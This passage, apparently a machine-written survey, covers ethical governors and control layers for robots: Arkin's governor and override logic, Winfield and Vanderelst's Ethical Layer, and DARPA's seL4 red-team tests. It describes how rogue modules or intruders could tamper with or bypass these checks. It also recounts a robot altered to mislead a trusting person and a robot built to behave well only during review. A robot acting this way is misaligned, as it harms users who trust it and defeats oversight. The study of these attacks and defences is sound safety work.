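A more capable rogue module could leave the governor running but tamper with its records. The governor ignores any rule whose "active" flag is off, so a module with access to the rules could disable the protection of hospitals by changing one flag. It could also delete the statement that a hospital is nearby. The governor's position doesn't prevent either attack. The designer would have to keep other modules from writing to the governor's memory, for instance with the hardware boundaries that Saltzer and Schroeder describe.

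The override could also bypass the governor. Arkin and colleagues believe that a robot should always obey the laws of war, but they follow the philosopher Michael Walzer in allowing that a human commander might have to break those laws in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". The override would need two validated messages, in the right order, from two different authorised people. Neither message may originate on the robot's own launching platform, which helps protect against rogue modules because a program on board could not authorise its own attack. The robot would also report the override immediately to military lawyers and international authorities.

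Blocking a shot is much simpler. One operator can do it at the console, as with an emergency stop. Arkin and colleagues combine the governor's decision with the override by exclusive or, a logical operation in which the override reverses whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor's decision | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Don't fire | Off | Weapon locked |
| Don't fire | On | Weapon can fire |
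| May fire | Off | Weapon can fire |
| May fire | On | Weapon locked |

Read literally, this rule could turn an emergency stop into permission to fire. Suppose the governor has approved an attack on a lorry, but the operator realises it is the wrong lorry and switches the override on, which locks the weapon. The lorry then passes a mosque, and the governor withdraws its approval. If the override is still on, the table now allows the weapon to fire, although nobody has given the two authorisations. An engineer could avoid this by using separate signals for stopping and releasing the weapon, and giving the stop signal priority.

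Arkin and colleagues don't recommend the override and say it might be wise to leave it out. Without it, they argue, the robot "can only err on the side of not firing". This is too optimistic, since the governor would still permit an attack if the map left out a cemetery or the robot misidentified its target. In Arkin's online survey for the same project, 59 per cent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. An override would take that right away when refusal matters most.

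If someone removes the governor, Arkin and colleagues want the system to warn the operator of the consequences, keep reporting violations, and require two trigger pulls, one before the warning and one after it. These measures may restrain a soldier who expects an inquiry, but the thieves in the story of the stolen NATO robot could ignore the warnings or delete the software that displays them.

### Why blocking can't enforce every duty

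Even a perfectly protected governor has a limit if all it can do is refuse. The computer scientist Fred Schneider explained it in his 2000 paper "Enforceable Security Policies". He considered monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at some definite point, after which nothing the program does could put it right. Two rules for a hospital robot show the difference:

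- Never hand out a sedative without a prescription.
- Bring water, sooner or later, to every patient who asks for it.

The monitor can enforce the rule about sedatives by stopping the robot before it hands one over. It can't enforce the rule about water this way, because no single step breaks that rule. The robot could always bring the water later, and stopping it ensures that it never will. If the rule sets a deadline of nine o'clock, the monitor can detect at nine that the robot has broken it, but stopping the robot can't prevent the deadline from passing. Schneider's result also means that the monitor can't enforce requirements that nobody can check from a single run, such as a requirement that the robot would have treated a different patient in the same way.

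Even the obligations in Arkin's governor work as permits. "Enemy convoys must be engaged" allows an attack that the controller has already proposed, but the governor doesn't fire if the controller never proposes one. The governor's procedure includes one positive duty. If it refuses an attack because the target has surrendered or is wounded, it notifies friendly forces to take the person prisoner. It reaches that step only by checking a proposed attack, so it would do nothing for a wounded soldier whom the controller had ignored.

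Arkin's governor can only block actions. This is mostly harmless in a weapon, because not firing is usually safer. But a hospital robot also has to call a nurse when a patient stops breathing. If its planning software fails to do so, the robot needs a component that can start actions, as Vanderelst and Winfield's Ethical Layer can. However, an intruder who rewrites the rules of such a component gains more power than one who rewrites the governor's.

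### From soldiers to patients and carers

Arkin's group later adapted the governor for healthcare, where it does start actions. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, which makes it harder for carers to tell what they feel. This can harm both the relationship and the patient's care. In work with Tufts University, the group designed a robot that watches the patient and the carer. Its governor takes its rules from occupational therapy guides instead of the laws of war. If the patient and carer start shouting at each other, or one begins to leave the room, the governor makes the robot intervene with words or gestures.

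The group kept the division between gathering evidence and applying rules, but where the military governor blocks or allows a request, the healthcare governor selects a response to an event. The group also changed the ethical adaptor, which now estimates the carer's empathy and the patient's shame and embarrassment, and lets the robot respond with subtler cues before a quarrel escalates. Arkin told Weng that the hard part was recognising when someone was losing their dignity. In early 2017 the group was testing the robot with people aged 50 or over and had not yet tried it with Parkinson's patients.

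This governor can do what a blocking monitor can't, but it doesn't protect against rogue modules, because it monitors the two people rather than the requests of the robot's other software. To guard against a faulty module, a manufacturer would have to add a separate check on the robot's own actions.

### Governors as software agents

Other researchers tried to make the governor's decisions easier to verify. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher proposed dividing the work between a central arbiter and several evidential reasoners, each responsible for one ethical concern. One might simulate collisions to judge safety, while another assesses privacy, which a simulation of moving bodies can't measure. The arbiter would then decide by explicit rules. Engineers could analyse the arbiter separately, though they would still need to check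 whether each reasoner supplied accurate evidence.

Dennis and Fisher also describe Ethan, an earlier system for unmanned aircraft. Its decision-maker is a belief-desire-intention agent, a program that explicitly represents its beliefs, goals and commitments. In unusual situations, a planner offers the agent several plans, each labelled with the ethical principles it would break. The agent ranks the plans by a policy that depends on the situation. Its developers used model checking, which examines every possible behaviour of a mathematical model, to verify that the agent would choose a plan that broke a principle only if every other plan was worse.

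That is stronger evidence than a few successful simulations, but like the 2015 check, it depends on descriptions that other software supplies. A faulty planner could label a plan to fly into a crowd as harmless. Nallur adds that the method depends on the designers having foreseen the agent's operating context. Ethan also doesn't check the aircraft's ordinary decisions, on the assumption that testing or verification has already made them ethical. Like the ethical stack for DIARC, it therefore relies on other software to detect unusual situations.

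In 2021 Rafael Cardoso and colleagues, including Dennis and Fisher, built governors as belief-desire-intention agents in "Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI". Designers have since used the term "governor" for newer kinds of robot software, including the neuro-symbolic governor of 2026. A proof about the decisions of an agent like Cardoso's still assumes that the robot runs the agent unaltered and that nothing else controls its actuators.

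## The Ethical Layer and how it was turned against its purpose

Unlike Arkin's governor for military robots, the Ethical Layer can make a robot act as well as stop it. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield developed it at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory from Winfield's earlier work with much smaller robots. They later changed one line of its code, and the robot misled the person it was supposed to help. By 2018 Winfield seriously doubted whether safety-critical machines should make ethical decisions at all.

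### Trying out actions in simulation

The layer repeats four steps, about once a second in the later experiments:

1. List several things the robot could do next.
2. Simulate each one to predict what will happen to the robot and to any people nearby.
3. Score the predicted outcomes.
4. Make the robot carry out the best action, or stop it from carrying out a bad one.

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) explains the idea using the example of a person about to walk into a hole. A program called the consequence engine simulates each of the robot's four options. A safe outcome scores 0, a low-speed collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10.

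| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person were equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot would choose an action that is safe for itself. Here her danger depends on what the robot does, so it chooses the action that is least dangerous for her and moves ahead and to the right. It deliberately causes a collision, which an ordinary safety system would try to prevent. This is justified only if the prediction is correct, because the collision is unnecessary if she was about to turn aside anyway.

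The consequence engine runs alongside the robot's controller, and Winfield and colleagues note that the robot can work normally without it. This makes the engine easy to add to an existing robot. But the design fails the standard that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord drew from speed limiters, because someone could remove the engine and still have a usable robot.

### Simulation instead of proof

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) contrasts its method with checks that verify logical statements, and counts the 2015 chapter among these. Vanderelst and Winfield drew on a theory that people think by covertly rehearsing actions and perceptions instead of manipulating abstract symbols. But a robot could behave well without thinking like a person, so the practical differences between the two methods matter more than which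 one resembles human thought.

One of these differences is that a good physical simulation can predict consequences that nobody has written down. Briggs's robot drove into the red tower because no rule connected going straight with the tower's fall. A good simulation would show the tower falling without such a rule. It would also show a neighbouring tower toppling into the red one, provided the robot had detected both towers. The simulation wouldn't help if the operator lied about who owned the tower.

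Simulation also takes a predictable amount of time, whereas a theorem prover may run forever. The 2014 simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in each half-second between decisions. Winfield and colleagues used those 300 seconds to look 10 seconds ahead for each of 30 possible actions.

Simulating ten seconds ahead is enough to predict a fall. For COLT's plan to sell methamphetamine, the same simulation would show a robot mixing chemicals and nobody getting hurt, because the harm to customers would come weeks later. A logical rule against selling illegal drugs handles this case better.

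The methods also differ when every option is bad, because a ranking still selects the least bad one, while prohibitions can rule out all of them. In the 2016 version of Vanderelst and Winfield's design, the layer can request more options if none is satisfactory. For example, if opening a door would hit someone, the layer could propose warning them first. Vanderelst and Winfield present simulation as an addition to logic. A designer could reasonably use logic for legal and social rules and simulation for physical harm.

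### One robot and two people in danger

Winfield and colleagues tested the consequence engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Robot A had the engine, and other e-pucks stood in for people. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm across, in a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena. A tracking system gave A the robots' positions, and the simulation already contained a map of the arena. A therefore didn't have to recognise a hole or a person, and it couldn't have responded to a change in the arena.

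On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When one proxy headed for the hole, A always intercepted it, and the proxy's obstacle avoidance turned it away. A did much worse with two proxies that started at equal distances from the hole. In 33 runs, it saved at least one of them about 58 per cent of the time and both only 9 per cent.

In a talk about these experiments, Winfield (2025) says that A often dithered because the engine could change its decision every half second. On one run it could easily have reached the second proxy but failed to, and both fell in. The successes owed a lot to chance, because small differences in timing or position sometimes made the engine detect danger to one proxy before the other. A's priorities were reasonable, but it would probably have saved more proxies if it had kept to its first choice for a few seconds.

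### What the model checker proved

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield used model checking to test whether a consequence engine makes the choices its designers intend. The e-puck's engine was written in Python and their model checker analysed Java, so they wrote a new version. They also improved the 2014 rule, which let the robot choose an action that sent it into the hole even when another action kept the person equally safe. The new engine first selects the actions that are best for people, then narrows those to the ones that are best for the robot.

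The checker needed a finite number of situations, so a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre replaced the arena. The robot could move to any square in one step. At every step, each of two people had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

Dennis and her colleagues proved that the robot always reaches its goal, and that if it perceives a person in danger and a safe path to them, that person doesn't fall into the hole. They couldn't prove that nobody falls in, because in this model someone often does.

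They also calculated that the first person never falls into the hole, but the second does about 72 per cent of the time. The robot's first move always takes it to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, and from there the hole lies between it and the second person. The engine assesses only one action at a time, so it can't take into account that a harmless move now will leave it unable to help later. The high figure partly reflects the crude grid and doesn't predict how the e-pucks would do, but it does show that an engine can follow its rules perfectly and still let most of the people in one position fall.

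A second proof covered only the engine. The checker gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: the person or the robot falls into the hole, or the person or the robot has a collision. That makes 16 combinations per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 in total. The checker proved that the engine never selects an action it predicts will put the person in the hole unless it predicts the same for every other action.

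This is strong evidence that the engine applies its priorities correctly. But it assumes the simulator's predictions are accurate and somebody has chosen the right priorities. It also covers only the Java version, not the program that drove the e-pucks, and like a proof about Cardoso's governors, it assumes nobody has altered the program.

### Asimov's laws on two humanoid robots

Vanderelst and Winfield next used two Naos, humanoid robots about 60 cm tall. The blue one had the Ethical Layer, and the red one stood in for a person. Overhead cameras tracked both robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with two destinations, A and B. In each experiment, one destination counted as dangerous.

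The layer had at most five options to compare: going to A, going to B, or going to one of three points on the person's predicted path. For each option it predicted how far the person would end up from the danger, d metres, and calculated their safety as:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This gives a safety value of about 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 cm and almost 1 at a metre. If the person's safety was above 0.75, meaning they would stop more than about 36 cm from the danger, the layer considered the robot's own safety and any order it had received. Otherwise it considered only the person's safety. This reproduces the ranking in Asimov's laws, which put protecting people first, obeying orders second and self-preservation third.

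| Situation | What the robot did | What it demonstrates |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is heading for danger; the person stands still and gives no order | Went to the safe place instead | Self-preservation |
| The same, but the person orders it to the dangerous place | Went to the dangerous place | Obedience comes before self-preservation |
| The person is heading for danger | Went closer to the danger than the person did, to block their path | Protecting people comes before self-preservation |
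| The same, but the person has ordered the robot elsewhere | Stopped the person, then carried out the order | Protecting people comes before obedience |

The robot followed the laws in all four experiments, but the conditions favoured it. It could walk at 8 cm a second and the person at only 3. The person also walked in a straight line and halted automatically within half a metre of the robot, whereas a real person might step round it. In the second experiment, a spoken sentence was enough to send the robot into danger, so a robot that obeys orders in this way also needs a way to determine whose orders to obey.

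Vanderelst and Winfield then added a second person, so that one was heading for danger at A and the other for danger at B. They expected a sensible robot to go first to whoever was closest to danger, but theirs saved the slower of the two. The layer added up both people's safety and chose the action with the highest total, which favoured the person who still had further to go. They hadn't foreseen this and argued that it showed the need for verification. But verification could have caught the problem only if someone had specified who should come first. A proof that the layer always chooses the highest total would have succeeded without revealing it.

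### The shell game

In the shell game, a street swindle, the player bets on which cup hides a ball. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a player helped by Walter, a robot assistant with X-ray vision. Walter points out the right cup and stops the player from choosing the wrong one.

They staged a version of this with the two Naos in an arena of the same size. Two marked positions on the floor served as buttons, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. The blue robot knew which button was correct. The red robot, again standing in for a person, didn't know and started walking towards one of the buttons.

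The blue robot could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button. It worked out from the person's direction of movement which button they were heading for, and assumed that they would follow its advice if it pointed. Vanderelst and Winfield tested three versions of the robot, which differed in one line of code:

| Version | If the person heads for the correct button | If the person heads for the wrong button |
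|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Does nothing | Points to the correct button, and the person changes course |
| Competitive | Walks to the correct button and blocks the person | Walks to the correct button and lets the person lose |
| Aggressive | Points to the wrong button, and the person changes course | Does nothing |

The competitive robot wins the game for whoever programmed it. The aggressive robot makes the person lose without gaining anything itself, which it can do only because the person trusts its advice.

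The line of code that differs calculates how desirable each outcome is. The layer uses the same formula as for Asimov's laws, but d is now the distance from the wrong button. Suppose the buttons are a metre apart and the person is heading for the correct one. Two of the robot's options are enough to show the effect:

| Robot's action | Person's final distance from the wrong button | Ethical robot's score | Aggressive robot's score |
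|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 m | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Point to the wrong button | 0 m | 0.08 | −0.08 |

The ethical robot chooses the higher score, 1.00, and does nothing. The aggressive robot negates each score before choosing the higher one, which is now −0.08, so it points to the wrong button. The two robots make identical predictions, and better predictions would make both more effective. The competitive robot replaces the person's score with one for its own final position.

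### Is the layer a small target?

Based on the experiment, Vanderelst and Winfield warn that a manufacturer might build in subtly unethical behaviour to exploit its customers, which they compare to Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions. They say no technical measure would prevent this, although standards and the fear of exposure might discourage it. Users or support engineers might also choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest offering no adjustable settings, but this gives up the adaptability they listed in 2016 as an advantage of a separate layer.

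Vanderelst and Winfield consider malicious hacking the most serious danger. In their nightmare scenario, someone alters the ethics settings of an entire fleet of driverless cars and turns the cars into weapons. They think cars without explicit ethics would be far harder to turn into weapons, though hackers can attack those too. They believe an ethical robot is uniquely vulnerable because its behaviour depends on a small number of rules.

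The experiment supports only part of this argument. It shows that an altered layer can be dangerous, but not that an outsider could alter a protected one. Vanderelst and Winfield edited their own program and controlled the robots from a desktop computer. The number of lines they changed doesn't show how hard an attack would be, because an intruder would first have to gain access to the code.

A small component gives an attacker who has already got in less to find and change, but its size also helps the defender keep attackers out. Anderson required the checking mechanism to be small enough for complete analysis, and a manufacturer can inspect a few rules and monitor them for changes far more thoroughly than it can a whole driving system.

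It is also doubtful that ordinary robots are much harder to turn into weapons. A driverless car needs to predict where pedestrians will go, and its planner has to rank routes that avoid them above routes that don't. Someone who could reverse that ranking might not need an ethics layer to turn the car into a weapon. The argument is stronger for future machines, because Vanderelst and Winfield expect ethical robots to need an understanding of people's weaknesses, preferences and emotions. A hacked companion robot could use that understanding to manipulate a lonely person.

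Their point about fleets also still holds. If manufacturers standardise the layer, as the two recommend, and every vehicle accepts the same updates, an attack that works on one may work on all of them.

### Encryption, servers and the fallback

Vanderelst and Winfield consider encryption and server authentication as defences against hacking. In a 2016 blog post, also called *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Winfield describes a server that issues a cryptographic "ethics ticket", which the robot needs to switch on its ethical functions. By 2018, he and Vanderelst thought neither defence would deter the most determined hackers, especially those willing to steal the keys.

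There are weaknesses besides stolen keys. The robot has to decrypt its rules to use them, so it needs access to the key. In the shell game, the change was to the code that calculates scores, and a server that authenticated only a separate file of rules would miss such a change. The server would have to check the code too, and the program that carries out the check would also need protection. One option is secure boot, in which trusted code verifies other software before it runs.

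The 2016 preprint of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* proposes disabling the robot if authentication fails, but the 2018 version proposes letting it carry on without its explicit ethics.

The later choice makes sense for a robot like theirs, whose ordinary controller already avoids collisions. Without the layer, the robot won't rescue anyone, but it also won't use its predictions to mislead people. For an ethical substrate, such as the one in the story of the stolen NATO robot, it would be a poor choice because the higher-level modules would then run unchecked.

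### What a defender of the substrate can reply

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord rule out this attack by assumption. A better reply is that leaving out the substrate doesn't remove the danger. The robot's modules can still contain goals, predictions about people and their own ethical rules, and these modules are easier to replace than a layer beneath them. A defender could also limit the substrate to blocking actions. If someone reversed the verdicts of such a layer in the shell game, it would approve pointing to the wrong button, but the robot would point there only if another module proposed it. The Ethical Layer proposes and enforces actions itself, so it can cause this harm without a rogue module.

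The drawback is that the layer can't rescue anyone, and if someone reversed it, it could still stop a robot from giving a patient her medicine. The designer therefore has to decide how much ability to help is worth the risk of misuse.

The reply also doesn't address dishonest manufacturers. If the company that installs the substrate writes bad rules, protecting the substrate from tampering preserves those rules. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone can't guarantee the security of ethical robots, and that regulation and legislation will also be needed.

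### How Winfield's view changed

In his 2016 blog post, Winfield wrote that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, and that they might be unavoidable for some uses, such as driverless cars. He wanted to make it impossible to hack a robot's ethics. He withdrew that judgement of the benefits and risks in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), writing that even with strong governance, the risk of someone compromising the ethics raised "very serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots.

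He continued to support the research. In his contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), he describes such robots as a scientific way to find out what an explicitly ethical machine requires. He also says he remains sceptical about using them in the real world. These positions are compatible because a laboratory robot can test a theory of moral behaviour even if it isn't safe to sell.

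Winfield, Michael and colleagues argue in *Machine Ethics* that all robots that could cause harm should be designed to avoid unethical outcomes, but that it is "by no means clear" that anyone should build robots that reason about ethics. They knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, including Bringsjord's akratic robot, and of no explicitly ethical machine in real-world use.

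If such machines enter use, Winfield and his co-authors want a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society to examine the rules. They also want the robot to log every ethical decision, and people to review all of these decisions during a probationary period. This could catch mistakes like the Nao's preference for the slower person, which its designers discovered only by watching it. It offers less protection against a dishonest manufacturer, who could program a robot to behave well only during the review, much as Volkswagen's software recognised when a car was being tested and reduced its emissions until the test was over.

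## A verified kernel under attack: seL4 and the Little Bird helicopter

Vanderelst and Winfield altered their own code, and Arkin's group worked in simulation, so no hostile outsider has tested either design. But DARPA hired professional hackers to attack a quadcopter and a helicopter that used seL4, the kernel that partly inspired the 2015 proposal. seL4 has no ethical component, but the attacks show how well a lower layer can contain a hostile program above it.

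### What the proofs establish

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the hardware. Device drivers and file systems run above it as ordinary programs. It has about 10,000 lines of code in the language C, few enough for its designers to prove things about all of them.

The central proof, which Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* dates to 2009, concerns functional correctness. It shows that the code can do only what its specification allows:

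behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the specification

This rules out many of the programming errors that hackers exploit, such as writing past the end of a region of memory. It doesn't show that the specification requires enough. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), Klein, Andronick and colleagues give a simplified specification of the scheduler, which decides what runs next. This specification lets the kernel pick any program that is ready, or none, so a kernel that never picked the ethics check would satisfy it.

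Later security proofs establish integrity, meaning that a program can't change data unless the system's access policy permits it, and confidentiality, meaning that a program can't learn another's secrets without permission. On some processors, the proofs extend to the binary code the machine runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

### Capabilities

seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability is a token that combines a reference to one object, such as a region of memory or a message channel, with a set of rights over it. The kernel stores the tokens, so programs can use them but can't forge them. A program without the token for a device has no way to reach it.

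On the hospital robot, the designer could give the ethics layer the only token for sending commands to the motor driver. The conversation module would get only a token for sending requests to the ethics layer, so every request would have to pass the check. The conversation module also couldn't rewrite the ethics layer, because it would have no token for that memory. The kernel can therefore provide both complete mediation and tamper resistance against hostile software.

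Programs can pass tokens to one another over some channels, which might seem to undermine this. The proofs include a property called authority confinement, which says that no program will ever gain more authority than the policy predicts. An engineer can therefore check the policy once, before the robot runs, for statements such as:

(conversation module, write, motor driver) ∉ policy

The tokens also have to match the policy. Klein and colleagues note that a running system contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and that a mistake in setting them up could create a security hole. Their tool CAmkES generates the set-up from a diagram of components and connections, along with a proof that the set-up matches the diagram. In 2018, its proofs about the communication code covered only one type of connection, and the argument from the diagram to the security of the whole vehicle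 was still informal. The kernel will also allow a direct connection from the conversation module to the motors if the designer draws one.

### What the proofs assume

The project publishes its assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. Three of them matter particularly for a robot:

- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel has loaded correctly. The proofs leave out about 1,200 lines of start-up code.
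- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.

The last assumption is a practical problem because cameras and network cards often write to memory without going through the processor. An engineer has to verify the drivers for these devices or use hardware that limits which memory the devices can reach. The proofs for ARM processors also assume that about 340 lines of low-level code are correct, and the confidentiality proof doesn't cover secrets that leak through the timing of a program's actions.

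### Dividing up a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tried to build vehicles that could withstand hacking. Its air team worked first on a small quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself but usually carries a safety pilot. Each aircraft has a flight computer, which reads the sensors and keeps the aircraft stable, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and manages the camera.

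The team put seL4 on the mission computers. On the quadcopter, they ran the camera and Wi-Fi software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Linux. Separate components handled the radio, the encryption and the link to the flight computer. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) says the virtual machine could send the rest of the system only the outlines of objects the camera had detected. The encryption component held the keys and forwarded only authenticated commands to the flight computer.

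Boeing's engineers divided the Little Bird's software similarly. They rewrote the part that manages flight routes but kept most of the old camera and data-recording software, each in its own Linux virtual machine. They also added a component that authenticates the ground station and another that checks its level of authority. For instance, a station needs level 3 to operate the camera and level 4 to steer the aircraft.

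The Little Bird's flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without comparable proofs. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, consider this acceptable because the mission computer isolates the flight computer from the outside world. The same reasoning could help a robot maker who can't replace the software in a motor controller. But it holds only if there is no other route to that controller, and someone with physical access to the robot might create one.

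### What the attackers could reach

The attackers, known as the Red Team, had the design documents and the source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes six-week assessments at the start of the programme and after its first two phases. The table also includes the final flight, on 9 February 2017.

| Test | The attackers' access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the programme, original software | Full documentation and source code | They took over the quadcopter in flight and compromised the Little Bird within an hour |
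| End of phase 1, quadcopter | The same knowledge, wireless attacks only | They couldn't break in |
| End of phase 2, both aircraft | The same knowledge, plus full administrator rights in a Linux virtual machine | They could wreck the software inside it but couldn't get out |
| Final flight, Little Bird | An infected USB device and malicious camera software | They compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect safe flight |

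Phase 2 was the most demanding of the software tests because the attackers started inside the virtual machine with root access, which gave them full control of its copy of Linux and let them run any program there. During one flight, they destroyed the quadcopter's vision software from inside, but everything needed for flight kept working.

A public demonstration in April 2017 shows how the containment works. An unverified version of the quadcopter's software had a flaw that let attackers enter the virtual machine over Wi-Fi and read memory outside it. They found the encryption keys and replaced them with their own. The operator lost contact, and the attackers landed the quadcopter in "hostile territory". In the verified version, the attackers ran the same search and found only blank memory. They then started a program that copied itself until Linux crashed. This cut off their own access,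 and the operator restarted the virtual machine by radio within seconds.

The Little Bird's final flight tested two routes that an insider or a dishonest supplier might use to attack it, a USB port and a camera. The helicopter had the USB port because it stored its flight data on a removable drive. The camera was a more interesting target because it can guide the helicopter. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the helicopter can circle whatever spot the camera is locked on to. The malicious camera software tried to send the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot aboard, while DARPA's *HACMS* says there were two test pilots.

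In its final report, the Red Team called the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack", and found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts. Failing to find one in six weeks doesn't prove that none exists, but the result agrees with a proof that the programs should stay apart. Together, they are much stronger evidence than either would be alone.

A later public challenge provides weaker evidence. At the hacking convention DEF CON in 2021, DARPA invited anyone to attack the quadcopter, and nobody took control of it. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that visitors could do what they liked to the camera software, but the organisers had disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly. Attackers at a convention also have far less time than the Red Team had.

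These tests support an important part of the case for an ethical substrate. If the hospital robot were divided this way, an intruder with complete control of the conversation module still couldn't command the motors directly or delete the ethics layer. The tests don't show that the ethics layer would respond correctly to the intruder's requests.

### Commands that nobody judges

HACMS deliberately left that problem out. Cofer and colleagues assume that an authorised user may issue any command, "including commands that would crash or otherwise destroy" the aircraft. They thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military vehicle. The software therefore checks who sent a command and whether it is well formed, and would treat an authenticated order to fly into a crowd like any other.

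The COLT module in the 2015 story would also pass such checks, because Illium's staff installed it deliberately and it would have a valid token for sending requests.

The camera poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Isolation can keep the camera software from rewriting the flight program, but the camera also has a legitimate channel for sending the helicopter a position to circle. Malicious camera software can send a false position through that channel without breaching the isolation. The mission computer therefore has to check the requested position as well as the source of the message.

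The engineers added a geofence, which keeps the helicopter inside a rectangle on the map. It works at two points:

1. When someone uploads a route, the software rejects it if it would cross the boundary.
2. During flight, the software compares the helicopter's position and velocity with the boundary. If the helicopter is about to cross, the software makes it circle inside the rectangle.

The second check is necessary because the helicopter doesn't always follow an uploaded route. It may be following the camera, or a ground operator may be setting its heading directly.

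The geofence is the closest thing in HACMS to an ethical substrate. It checks what a command would do, it overrides the software above it, and seL4 protects it from tampering. Fisher and colleagues report that the team also proved its code correct. The proof was possible because the rule involves only a rectangle, a position and a velocity. A rule against harming patients would need far more information. The geofence's rectangle has no height, so the fence alone wouldn't stop a dive into the ground inside it.

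### What the work cost

Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, and Klein and colleagues estimate that all the proofs specific to it took another 18. They compare it with L4Ka::Pistachio, a similar kernel without such proofs, which took six person-years, so the verified kernel took about 3.3 times as much work. Fisher and colleagues instead count 11 person-years for the proof of correctness and nine for improving the tools. The proof ran to about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of code.

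Later systems can reuse the kernel's proofs. For a system that suits the method, Klein and colleagues estimate the remaining proof work in person-weeks. That estimate excludes ordinary engineering. According to DARPA, the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. Boeing had to replace the Little Bird's mission processor, which lacked the hardware support that seL4 needs to run virtual machines.

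An ethics layer would benefit less from reuse than a kernel does. Hospital robots and helicopters both need the programs they run to be isolated from one another, so one proof of that isolation can serve both, but they need different ethical rules. Manufacturers might share a verified checker for formal proofs, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest, but each would still have to justify the rules and facts it supplied.

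The kernel adds little delay. A one-way message between programs took 227 processor cycles in seL4, against 206 in an unverified kernel. At a billion cycles a second, 227 cycles take less than a quarter of a microsecond. The theorem prover in the gun simulations took up to three seconds, so the delay in an ethical substrate would come almost entirely from the reasoning.

### When the attacker holds the machine

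The thieves in the story of the stolen NATO robot could avoid all these protections by replacing the software that provides them. HACMS didn't test this. Fisher and colleagues say their threat model excluded attackers with physical access, because remote attacks can hit many vehicles at once. HACMS relaxed this slightly for the final flight by letting a simulated insider plug in a USB device, but nobody could replace the kernel or rewire the aircraft. Rockwell Collins also excludes hardware attacks such as Rowhammer, which changes stored data by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells.

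Secure boot is the standard defence against replaced software. The chip contains a small start-up program that nobody can rewrite, and the manufacturer permanently stores a public key, or a fingerprint of one, in the chip. When someone switches the robot on, the checks run in a chain:

1. The start-up program checks the manufacturer's digital signature on the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system.
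2. The boot loader checks the signature on the kernel.
3. The kernel, or a trusted program that it starts, checks the ethics layer before any higher-level module runs.

If a signature is wrong, the robot doesn't start. Thieves could still overwrite the storage chip, but they couldn't sign their version without the manufacturer's private key. The hardware that starts this chain is called a hardware root of trust because every later check depends on it.

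Secure boot checks software when it loads, but a correctly signed program may still contain a flaw that lets an attacker take it over later. A verified kernel's isolation then limits the damage. The kernel's proofs assume that the right kernel has loaded, and secure boot gives the owner a reason to believe that it has.

The chain also has weak points. A flaw in the start-up program is especially serious because nobody can rewrite that program. In 2018 the security researcher Kate Temkin disclosed such a flaw in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch console. It let anyone with physical access to the console run their own software before the signature checks, and Nvidia couldn't correct the program in chips it had already sold. Thieves could also install an old version of the operating system that has a valid signature and a known flaw, unless the hardware records the oldest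 version it may accept. Secure boot doesn't protect against a dishonest manufacturer or a stolen signing key.

Even perfect secure boot protects only the computer it runs on, so thieves could bypass it by connecting their own computer to the motors. Motor controllers that accept only signed commands, as the speed-limiter comparison suggested, can prevent this if a security chip holds the signing key and releases it only when the robot has started with the approved software. The thieves would then also have to extract the key or replace the motor controllers, but a hospital that wanted to repair its own robot would face the same obstacles.

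### Full control of a commercial robot

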